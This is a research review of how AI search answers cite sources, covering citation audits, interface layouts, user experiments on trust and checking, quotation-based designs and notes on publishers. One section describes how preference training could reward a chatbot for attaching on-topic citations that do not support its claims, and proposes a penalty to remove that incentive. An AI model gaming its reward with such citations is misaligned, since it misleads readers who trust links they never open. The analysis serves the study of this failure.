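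Correcting evidence and citations with software isn't guaranteed to work either. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested software that corrected the retrieved evidence and the citations in answers to scientific questions. The software's answers stayed much closer to the cited documents than GPT-5.5's, scoring 0.76 against 0.42. But the corrective steps brought no statistically significant improvement, so the gap may have had other causes.

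### A supported claim can still be wrong

Perfect citation recall and precision would show that an answer matches its sources, but not that the sources are right. For example, a system can cite the coffee seller's journal accurately, and its answer could still be wrong.

In the health audit, citation support and accuracy seemed unrelated. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews' accuracy against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and found a correlation of 0.01 between accuracy and citation support. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have answered mainly from its training and added links afterwards, or the cited pages may have been out of date.

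But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for leaving out things the physicians wanted, and only 11% were for stating something wrong. An overview can have support for every sentence it contains and still omit the most important one. The audit of chatbot conversations compared individual claims, and those that no page supported scored lowest for factual accuracy. Citation support is therefore probably some evidence that a claim is true, though it doesn't prove it.

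In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes, and cited an article on PayPal's own website. The link was real, PayPal was very well placed to know, and the article did name Chriss as chief executive. But the article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

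## Where citations appear and what readers do with them

Few readers open a citation, whether or not it supports its sentence, so most see only the number, logo, title or list of links that the answer displays. Designers decide how much of this to show and where, and their choices can affect both how often people check an answer and how much they trust it without checking.

### Layouts in use

In the first week of July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania asked nine chatbots the same 30 questions and recorded how they displayed their sources. All nine, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, put markers inside the text. Six also listed sources in a sidebar, five in a footer under the answer and two in a header above it. The markers included numbers, website icons and short pieces of text. Users could click a reference in every chatbot, and in seven they could also hover over one to see a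 preview.

Claude gave exactly ten references every time, whatever the question, which Ouyang and Narechania think reflects a fixed setting in the software. DeepSeek averaged about two. A reader would have been mistaken to take Claude's ten references as a sign of unusually thorough research.

Companies redesign these products often, so the counts apply only to July 2025. But the basic design choices seem to have lasted. In October 2026, Warren and colleagues still described citations and links as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and noted that the best way to present sources was unclear. Google's icons and cards, described earlier, reflect the same choices.

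Most of these designs differ in how much they show at first and how close they put the details to the claim, and four layouts cover the combinations.

| Layout | What the reader sees at first | Where the source details are |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Markers only | In a list that opens with a button above the answer |
| Hover card | Markers only | On a card that appears when the cursor rests on a marker |
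| Footer | Markers and all source details | Below the answer |
| Sidebar | Markers and all source details | Beside the answer, level with the sentence |

### What essay writers did with four layouts

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared these layouts in an experiment with 372 people. Each participant wrote a short argumentative essay on a US policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot running on one of Perplexity's search models. The researchers assigned the layouts at random. All four layouts showed the same source details: a title, the website's name and icon, and a short extract.

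Participants had to watch a video on how to use their layout, then exchange at least four messages with the chatbot, write at least 50 words and cite at least four different sources. The table shows averages per person.

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over markers in the text | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
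| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading opened sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Citations in the chatbot's answers | 26 | 26 | 26 | 27 |

People hovered far more often than they clicked in every layout. Those with the sidebar or footer hovered over cards much more often, while those with the other two layouts hovered over the markers instead. Together, the two kinds of hover total about 24 for the collapsible list, 23 for hover cards, 36 for the footer and 41 for the sidebar. The higher totals may not mean more reading, because cards that are always on the screen take up space and the cursor will sometimes cross them by accident, perhaps on its way to the essay editor.

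People with the collapsible list, however, opened the most sources and spent three times as long reading them as people with hover cards. This is probably because a bare marker doesn't describe its source, and clicking was a quick way to find out what it was. The hover card showed the title and an extract, and most people didn't then open the source. This probably saved them some pointless visits, but the extract may not contain the claim.

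Reading time also varied widely between people. With the collapsible list, its standard deviation was 136 seconds, about twice the average, which suggests that a few people read a lot and many read very little. Dividing total reading time by the number of visits gives only 15 to 20 seconds per visit in every layout. That may be long enough to recognize a publisher or find a figure on a short page, but not to read a report.

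Requiring citations probably made people interact with sources more than they usually would. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 394 people did a similar task with no minimum number of citations. They clicked sources 0.85 times on average with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards, about a fifth and a quarter of the later figures, respectively. The later experiment also had the instructional video and let people drag sources into their essays, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference. But the lower figures are a better guide to what people do when they don't have to cite anything. The collapsible list again had the most clicks and hover cards the fewest, so that pattern doesn't depend on the requirement.

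After the fourth message, people shown sources in footers cited far fewer of them, although they kept writing for about as long. He and Liu think this was because the sources were under earlier messages, so people had to scroll back to find them. Only about 39% of participants continued past the fourth message, so this result is based on fewer people than the others.

### Trust and essay quality

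He and Liu found no significant effect of layout on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was. They call this a "design safety zone", in which designers can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust. But each layout had only about 93 users, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether any layout helped people distrust the wrong ones.

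The essays gave the sidebar some support. A language model scored each essay on six critical thinking skills, including how well it combined sources and how well it judged the strength of evidence. For combining sources, the estimated difference between the sidebar and the collapsible list was

0.07*n* − 1.53

where *n* is the number of citations in the chatbot's answers. The sidebar therefore did worse when there were few citations and better when there were more than about 22, or four to five per answer. The average participant saw about 26. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar divides the reader's attention when there is little to keep track of, but works as an external memory when there are many sources.

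However, the number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking, so the sidebar may suit inquisitive people rather than citation-heavy answers. Hover cards also did better as citations increased, with significant gains in judging evidence (0.08 per citation) and in a combined score for source-related skills. Their estimate for combining sources was 0.06, close to the sidebar's 0.07, but it wasn't statistically significant. The reported analysis compared each layout only with the collapsible list, so it doesn't show that a sidebar is better than hover cards.

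The scores also measured writing, not verification. The model might well give a high mark to an essay that skillfully combined five sources its writer had never opened.

A prominent sidebar might also make an answer more persuasive. In the 2025 experiment, which included a group that saw no sources, He and Liu found that the sidebar increased participants' agreement with the policy they were writing about. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimated effect shrank as the number of citations increased. The shrinkage wasn't statistically significant, but if the estimate is right, it would remove most of the effect at 27 citations, the sidebar average in the later experiment. Persuasion isn't bad in itself if the evidence is good, but people may move toward the answer's position because of sources they have only glanced at.

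### What a citation does when nobody opens it

Some of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study trusted an article more because it had references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people react to AI citations the same way. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations.

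The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and readers saw the web address only when they hovered over a number. Some participants got valid links, which led to pages that Google returned for the text of the answer. These citations were post-hoc, meaning that they were found after the answer was written. Other participants got links to pages that Google had returned for an earlier participant's answer, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

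Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations wasn't significant.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracted 0.27, which left a gain of 0.13 over no citations. Most readers had no way to tell that the links were random, because the citation numbers looked the same in both groups and people hovered over a citation on only 9.8% of the answers that had one. For checking to explain the 0.27 reduction, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But random citations that people checked received an average rating of 7.55, and checking one didn't reduce people's trust in later answers.

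The gap between valid and random citations is therefore probably mostly due to chance differences between the two groups of people. The overall rise of about 0.4 points is a better estimate of the effect of a bracketed number by itself, but it is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people who check already have doubts. But checking could also create doubt if the cited page is irrelevant to the answer. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises another possibility, that checking a chatbot is often a routine habit that has little to do with trust. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it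 recorded only one trust rating for each answer. It therefore doesn't show that encouraging people to check will make them distrust good answers.

The effect was smaller in a much larger experiment. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine Google-generated answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some people saw the answers with clickable references, and others saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Relative to the length of the scale, the effect on trust was about a third as large as in Ding's experiment. An effect this small would rarely change anyone's mind about a particular answer, but it could matter across billions of answers.

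On seven of the topics, Li and Aral also randomly gave some people a version with one bad link. The link was broken on five topics and led to an irrelevant page on the other two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which they couldn't distinguish from no change. They found no sign that people noticed the bad link, even on the first answer, where people spent the most time.

They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Only one link was bad in each altered answer, so this comparison doesn't show how people would react if every reference were bad. The margin of error also allows for a fall in trust of about 0.05 points, more than half of what the references had added. For irrelevant pages alone, it allows for a fall of 0.14, which would more than cancel the gain.

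One of Google's original answers may be better evidence than the tampering. When Li and Aral searched for government policies to fight inflation, the answer included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so a reader could have spotted the mistake from the title alone. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly increased trust.

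### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

Trust ratings don't show whether people accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this directly with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

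Theta gave either a one-sentence answer or an answer with a paragraph of explanation. Half of each kind also had three real, relevant links to pages that were mostly accurate. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
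|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. An explanation alone made people more likely to accept any answer, as the persuasive format did in the invented example near the beginning.

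Nearly all AI answers contain an explanation, so the last two rows are the most relevant to current products. In those rows, sources reduced overreliance by only six percentage points, and people still accepted about three in four wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong.

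Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one on every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. People who click may be more careful in general, so opening a source may help less than these figures suggest.

An earlier part of the study again shows how much being observed affects whether people click sources. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, the participants clicked sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

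People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone, so removing explanations might reduce overreliance, but whether it would improve decisions overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. With half the answers wrong, people would make 52.6% correct decisions with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations. If 90% of answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Removing explanations from a mostly accurate chatbot would therefore cause people to reject more additional right answers than wrong ones, though accepting one wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting one right answer.

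Kim and colleagues got more encouraging results than the trust experiments partly because they measured something else, but their materials also made checking unusually easy. The questions had definite answers, and a reader who opened a page on Brazil's population could compare two numbers. The audits described earlier found that many real citations point to sources that don't contain the claim. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless links would presumably not help and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

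Easy access to the evidence also seems to have helped users of chatbots that analyze data. In experiments described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation opened the steps and results of the analysis in a floating window. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. They also exposed incorrect claims better than computer code did, presumably because the steps and results were easier to follow.

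### How training could reward useless citations

Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer answers with citations, whether or not the citations support the text, this process will reward the chatbot for adding them.

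Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes that suggest raters do. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a website asked questions of their own, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots that search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. In a simplified form, the chance that the first answer wins is

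1 / (1 + exp(−*s* − *βx*))

where *s* is the first chatbot's general advantage over the second, *x* is the first answer's lead on some feature, measured on a normalized scale, and *β* is how strongly that feature goes with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. Between two evenly matched chatbots, a lead of one unit in citations would go with a 55% chance of winning instead of 50%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%.

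For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare the claims with the cited pages. Raters seemed to value irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A chatbot that searches more widely may cite more pages of both kinds and also write a better answer, and raters may be responding to the answer rather than to the citations. But the result fits Ding's experiment, in which a random citation looked just like a valid one unless the reader hovered over it. Raters who don't open the links can't reward good citations because they can't tell which ones are good.

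The votes might also steer chatbots away from some useful sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, although fact-checkers often start there when they take bearings. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about the news.

If each supporting citation added 0.29 to an answer's score in training and each irrelevant one added 0.27, the easiest way to raise the score would be to attach pages that are on topic but don't state the claim. Such pages are much easier to find than ones that do state it, and readers find these bad citations hard to notice. The study doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to do this, but Miroyan and colleagues propose using their data to train models that predict preferences, perhaps combined with measures such as citation support.

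Adding such a measure could fix the incentive even if the automatic checker makes many mistakes. If a checker flags 80% of irrelevant citations but also 20% of supporting ones, and training subtracts *k* points for every flag, an irrelevant citation changes the score by 0.27 − 0.8*k* on average and a supporting one by 0.29 − 0.2*k*. With any penalty between about 0.34 and 1.45, irrelevant citations lower the score on average and supporting ones still raise it. A checker with this many false alarms would be a poor source of warnings for readers, but it could still be good enough for training. The chatbot might find other ways to raise its score, though, such as filling its answers with safe, easily cited statements like "Slugs feed mostly at night."

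## Showing the source passage beside the claim

He and Liu's source cards showed a short extract from each page, but the extract did not necessarily contain the claim a reader wanted to check. An answer could instead show the exact source passage next to the sentence that relies on it, so the reader could compare the two without opening another page.

In the slug example, where the halved seedling losses were really for copper tape, a reader with only a link has to open the article and find the right paragraph. If the answer displays the passage, "Beds ringed with copper tape lost half as many seedlings as bare beds", the reader can see the mistake straight away.

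Checker A, the fact-checker who investigated minimumwage.com, found a passage like this by hand when she searched a radio story for the institute's name. Software can find the passage for readers who wouldn't think to search for it, or whose search would fail because the chatbot had reworded it.

The passage has to be short. At about 240 words a minute, a user can read a 15-word passage in around four seconds but needs over 40 seconds for a 170-word one. In the earlier example, a decision worth $10 justified about 11 seconds of checking, which is only enough time to read the shorter passage.

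### Ways to tie an answer to exact words

The strictest design is verbatim quotation. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) gave GPT-4 extracts from relevant web pages and told it to answer in word-for-word quotations, with a few words of its own to join them. Software then searched the extracts for each quotation and linked the quotation to the extract that contained it. An invented or altered quotation has no exact match, so a system can reject it without interpreting it. This works only if the software compares the quotation with the page it fetched, not with text the model wrote from memory.

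In another design, the model writes in its own words and the reader clicks to open a highlighted passage from the source. In 2024, Gemini's "double-check" feature pointed users to specific sentences in a source, whereas Perplexity cited whole pages. If software copies the passage directly from the stored page, the model can't alter it, but it can still pick the wrong passage or write a sentence that claims more than the source does. For example, one answer Worledge and colleagues examined named a particular bone of the pelvis, while the source mentioned only the hip.

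Linking individual phrases helps when a sentence makes several claims. Gemini generated the claim that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The evaluators judged that the cited passage supported the soundtrack detail but not the year. A link at the end of the sentence appears to cover both. If each phrase had its own link, the reader would see that the year had no support.

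A system can also select the words in its sources that will support each sentence before it writes, and then write only from those. This approach, known as "attribute first, then generate", avoids the main weakness of post-hoc citation, which is that the system may cite a page that only shares keywords with the sentence. The model can still exaggerate when it rewrites a passage, and it may not have selected the passages that disagree.

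These designs were still uncommon in research when Schreieder and colleagues searched the literature in February 2025. Of the 134 papers they reviewed, only 13% aimed to quote evidence. Most cited whole documents (43%) or paragraphs (40%), and 12% cited single sentences, though that share was growing faster.

### What quotation costs the reader

Exact quotation makes an answer easier to check but often less pleasant to use. Worledge and colleagues had 31 people rate how useful answers to 480 questions seemed, and timed how long they took to decide whether the citations supported a sentence. The questions included ordinary Google searches and requests for medical advice. The table compares four of the seven kinds of answer tested.

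| Kind of answer | Average length | Citations per cited sentence | Citation errors in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations joined by a few words | 57 words | 1.2 | 3 of 1,383 (0.2%) |
| The same quotations, reworded and shortened | 33 words | 1.9 | 23 of 998 (2.3%) |
| GPT-4 without sources, citations added afterwards | 34 words | 3.1 | 34 of 193 (17.6%) |
| Gemini | 48 words | 1.0 | 28 of 244 (11.5%) |

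Sentences that GPT-4 wrote, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. They also had more than twice as many citations, which could explain most of the difference. But rewording also seems to slow checking. When GPT-4 reworded the quotations without shortening them, checking took over 40% longer, although citations per sentence rose by only about 12%. Readers can match identical words at a glance, but they have to think about whether a rewording means the same thing.

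Missing support was also easier to notice in the quoted answers. About 10% of their sentences lacked full support, and two-thirds of those had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. In the reworded and shortened answers, about 15% of sentences lacked full support. Two-thirds of those had citations that covered only part of the sentence, so a reader would have to check each citation to find the gap.

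People nevertheless found the quoted answers less useful. For a question about whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer listed four facts about the films and their directors but never said that the answer was "no". A request to explain the Episcopal Church to a third-grader produced a quotation about a "bicameral General Convention". Someone who asked how often to check their blood sugar got nine quotations in a row.

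The error rates come from two-year-old models, and newer ones would probably do better. Reworded text will probably still take longer to check, because the reader does the checking. Worledge and colleagues suggest mixing the styles within one answer, as journalists do, by quoting the claims that matter most and writing the rest freely. The slug answer could quote the trial's result and summarize the general advice.

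### What people did with evidence on the same screen

Few people follow links to another page, but more may open evidence already on the screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people, who each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two boxes beside the verdict to see the documents behind it. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

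Everyone saw the evidence boxes, but the researchers randomly varied the text that came with the verdict. Some people read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the system's certainty, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

| Text with the verdict | Opened every document | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
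|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Warren and colleagues describe the first column of figures as a proportion of documents, but it appears to be a proportion of people. Weighted by group size, the figures average 65%, close to the 64% of participants who opened everything.

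People who got a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanation or a single document told them enough. Their decisions weren't clearly worse, since there was no statistically significant difference between the groups in how often they used the AI's verdicts.

Across the groups, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. In Kim's experiment, the gap was only 3 points for answers with explanations and links. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and their participants had to answer and couldn't ask for more research.

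The experiment had no group without evidence, so it can't directly show how much the evidence helped. But people who saw no explanation told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as people who saw one. The certainty percentage couldn't have helped them, because it was high for half of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones. That leaves the documents, what people already knew and how plausible the verdicts sounded. Participants reported already knowing for certain whether a claim was true in only 2.5% of cases, so the documents probably helped a lot. But the experiment used only eight claims, so one or two implausible verdicts could have noticeably changed the result.

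Even with the evidence on the screen, people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, and most of them had opened every document.

### How far the task prompted checking

The task partly explains why participants opened documents so often. They were told to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and to consider only the information provided. After each claim, they reported which information they had used, with "evidence" as one of the options. Anyone who had skipped the documents was reminded that they were available, up to seven times before the last claim.

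The researchers had tried to make the evidence less dominant. In an early version, they asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The first three testers often focused on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the five-minute limit.

Having the documents on the same screen probably mattered as well. Kim's participants were also judging an AI's answers for a study, yet they clicked links only about a quarter of the time. Someone who wants to save their lettuces has no reason to act like a fact-checker and may face ten claims with a passage for each, so they would probably open far fewer. If a design depends on the reader seeing a particular passage, showing it from the start is safer than putting it behind a click.

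### Why evidence can help where explanations don't

In Kim's experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An honest account of how the AI reached its conclusion may not make that possible.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding the route.

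Highlighting the source passage can help users verify some answers but not others. Someone who asks where Albert Einstein was born can verify the answer from a highlighted sentence stating that he was born in Ulm, provided they trust the source. But if an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer liked the film. In Fok and Weld's example, the same review ends by calling the film terrible.

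Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experiments to see whether a person with an AI's help did better than either the person or the AI alone. The pair did better in all five experiments where Fok and Weld judged that the AI's explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's recommendation and a confidence score had the same effect without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the published experiments themselves, and knowing the results could have influenced which explanations they counted as allowing verification.

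A source passage that fails to support a claim doesn't prove that the claim is false. A single passage also can't verify a claim about every trial, such as that coffee grounds have failed in all of them, unless it comes from a review of all the trials.

Comparisons need more than one passage. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of three exits is closest. They suspect that drawing a route to one exit would help very little, while drawing the shortest route to each would make the answer easy to check. Similarly, users can't verify that copper tape works better than beer traps from a passage about tape alone. The answer has to show results for both, ideally from a trial that compared them.

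### What fact-checkers and chatbot users ask for

Professional fact-checkers want to see both the evidence and how the AI found it. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024. The interviewees wanted an AI tool to point to the specific parts of a document, image or recording that had led to its verdict. One asked for timestamps and screenshots from videos, partly to show her readers.

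The fact-checkers also wanted to know where the tool had searched, which terms it had used and why it had treated a source as relevant, so that they could repeat the search, just as they expect readers to be able to repeat theirs. One Polish fact-checker described guiding readers through every step, down to the page of a database. For the same reason, some avoided paid tools that their readers couldn't use. When an answer was uncertain, they preferred a reason, such as an unreliable study or missing data, to a percentage.

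Fact-checkers prefer passages from primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, because, as one put it, "media will provide interpretation". Researchers' automated fact-checking systems often rely on news articles and Wikipedia instead. An AI answer could quote a newspaper accurately and still not show the reader the original evidence. When a news report describes a clinical trial, the passage in the trial's own publication is usually more useful.

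A fact-checker would have more to check even after reading a well-chosen passage. One American journalist said she would still click through to every source to make sure it matched what the AI reported.

Alongside their YouGov survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The interviewees preferred excerpts from the sources to plain links, because excerpts took less effort to check and could expose claims the AI had made up. They wanted each excerpt next to the claim it supported, and they liked panels that opened within the conversation better than pop-ups.

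What the eight young people wanted is compatible with what the professionals wanted. An answer could show a short excerpt beside the claim, link it to its place on the full page, and keep the search terms in a panel for anyone who wants to repeat the search. But the young people were few and only reacted to pictures, so their responses can't show how often anyone would read the excerpts.

### Pointing readers to the doubtful parts

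A long answer may have too many claims for anyone to check them all, even with a passage for each. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a tool that directs readers to the claims that most need attention. Like the citation checkers described earlier, it splits a summary into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. Colours show the mix of labels in a sentence, and selecting a claim highlights the relevant passages in the sources.

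One summary of eight news articles stated that Hurricane Harvey had intensified quickly over unusually warm water and then struck Texas as a Category 5 storm. The tool marked the part about the water as supported and the part about the landfall as contradicted. It highlighted two sentences in the articles that described Harvey as a Category 4 hurricane at landfall, so a reader could find the mistake without reading all eight.

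Eighteen people tested the tool on summaries of 60 documents. With the documents in a plain list, they got an average of 6.3 out of 10 tasks right and took 12.3 minutes. When the tool arranged the documents by their relevance to each part of the summary, they got 8.6 right and took 8.2 minutes. Every version had the same coloured labels and highlighted passages, so these gains came from the arrangement. The gains were clearest in tasks such as working out which topics the documents covered. The arrangement made no significant difference when people had to find a claim that lacked evidence.

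The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the colours themselves help people catch errors. The colours could also do some harm, because a reader who inspects only the claims marked as doubtful relies on a language model's judgment for the rest. Automatic checkers sometimes approve claims that the source doesn't support, and the reassuring colour makes readers less likely to check them. Xu and colleagues leave the final judgment to the reader, who can open the evidence for any claim, including those marked as supported.

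### Exact words can still mislead

A quotation can match its source exactly and still misrepresent it. One claim in the *Show me the evidence* experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that distorted an earlier text. According to that text, a badly placed windmill might never recover the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

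In all three citation errors that Worledge and colleagues found in their sample of quoted answers, the quoted words were on the page but the page didn't support the claim. For a question about property rights in India, the system quoted the statement that the right to property is "not a Fundamental Right" from an exam question that asked which of two statements was correct. The statement is true, but the page didn't show that it was.

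Software that looks for an exact match can't detect a quotation taken out of context. Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "We found no evidence that coffee grounds halve slug damage." The words "coffee grounds halve slug damage" match the source exactly, but the report doesn't support that claim. Quoting whole sentences would prevent this particular mistake, and showing the sentences before and after would prevent others. But finding a qualification many pages later would require a separate search for opposing evidence, like the one Singha Roy and colleagues ran. Adding context also makes the passage longer to read, which removes some of its advantage over a link.

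Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could make an AI's explanation very persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to it, but they had only two documents per claim and up to five minutes to read them. Selective quotation would be harder to notice with longer sources.

Even when the passage represents its source fairly, reading it is still vertical reading. The reader learns whether the page contains the claim, but not whether the page is trustworthy. Warren and colleagues left out source names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results, and told participants that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Several participants complained that they couldn't fully trust documents without knowing where they came from.

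Some tried to guess from the format, the language and, most often, whether a document contained statistics, which they took as a sign of a respectable source. The historians who judged the College of Pediatricians by its footnotes made a similar mistake. A passage from the invented *Garden Trials Review* would pass this test easily, because it gives an exact figure for coffee grounds and doesn't mention that the publisher sells them.

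## Telling readers who is behind a source

A source passage shows what a page contains, but not why someone published it. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, and gets this constructed answer:

> Probably. If US wages rose to Danish levels, food would cost more and there would be fewer jobs. (Link: "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", minimumwage.com)
>
> Passage: "Danish wages would bring Americans pricier food and fewer jobs."

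This is the article that the fact-checkers, historians and students judged. The quotation is made up, but it fits the article's argument. The link works, the page contains the claim, and the passage appears right beside it, so an audit of citation support would give the answer full marks. The reader still doesn't know that the website has an interest in the question. One more line would tell them:

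> A public relations firm that has lobbied for restaurants and hotels created minimumwage.com and its parent group, the Employment Policies Institute.

The line takes about five seconds to read. The fact-checkers needed almost three and a half minutes on average to identify the firm, and most of the students never did. The line gives the reader a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake, but it doesn't show that the claim about jobs is false.

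The line telling readers who is behind a source has to draw on information from outside the source's own website, because a summary of the site's About page would probably make readers trust the article more.

Checking the article's claims one by one wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) point out that news can mislead through selective omission, missing context or questionable sourcing, and that a checker can't always reduce these problems to a single true or false statement.

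### How a system could write the line

The system first has to identify the publisher, which may mean using a website's About page to find the organization that runs it. It then searches for that organization's name, excluding the organization's own websites. It uses what others have written to draft a short note about who owns, funds or founded the publisher, with a source for each statement. If the system finds little, it has to say so in the note.

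*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the systems that already do similar work for whole news articles. A small language model first writes questions about the article, following instructions to ask about the publisher's reputation, possible biases, ownership, funding and editorial policies. Software then removes unsuitable questions, groups similar ones, and keeps one from each group.

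For each question, a model works out what information would answer it and adds search terms. The system searches a fixed collection of web pages, and a second model reorders the first 1,000 results. The system then judges whether each result is relevant, looks up the website's score in an existing dataset of trustworthiness ratings, and selects up to three relevant results that score at least 0.7. Finally, a model answers the questions with citations and condenses the answers into a report.

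A serious weakness of the trust filter is that it gives any website missing from the dataset a score of 0.0, which treats unknown sites as untrustworthy. A local newspaper or trade newsletter may be the only publication to have investigated an obscure lobbying group, and the filter could discard its report.

Another system repeats its searches until a model rates the evidence as sufficient, for up to five rounds. Zhang's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (2026), reports that in 2025 the system took about two minutes and cost about 50 cents per article. Two minutes is too slow for a user waiting for an answer with ten sources. But a publisher's ownership changes much less often than its articles do, so a system could prepare a note on the publisher once and reuse it. If 10,000 answers cited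 the same publisher, a 50-cent note would cost 0.005 cents per answer.

Zhang found that the model often stopped too early or not at all. It stopped after one round for 18 of 30 articles and used all five rounds for nine. He suggests estimating how well the evidence covers specific matters, such as the publisher's and author's backgrounds, instead of asking only whether there is enough evidence. When writing a note about a publisher, the system could keep searching until it had tried to identify the publisher's owner, main funders and any stake in the subject.

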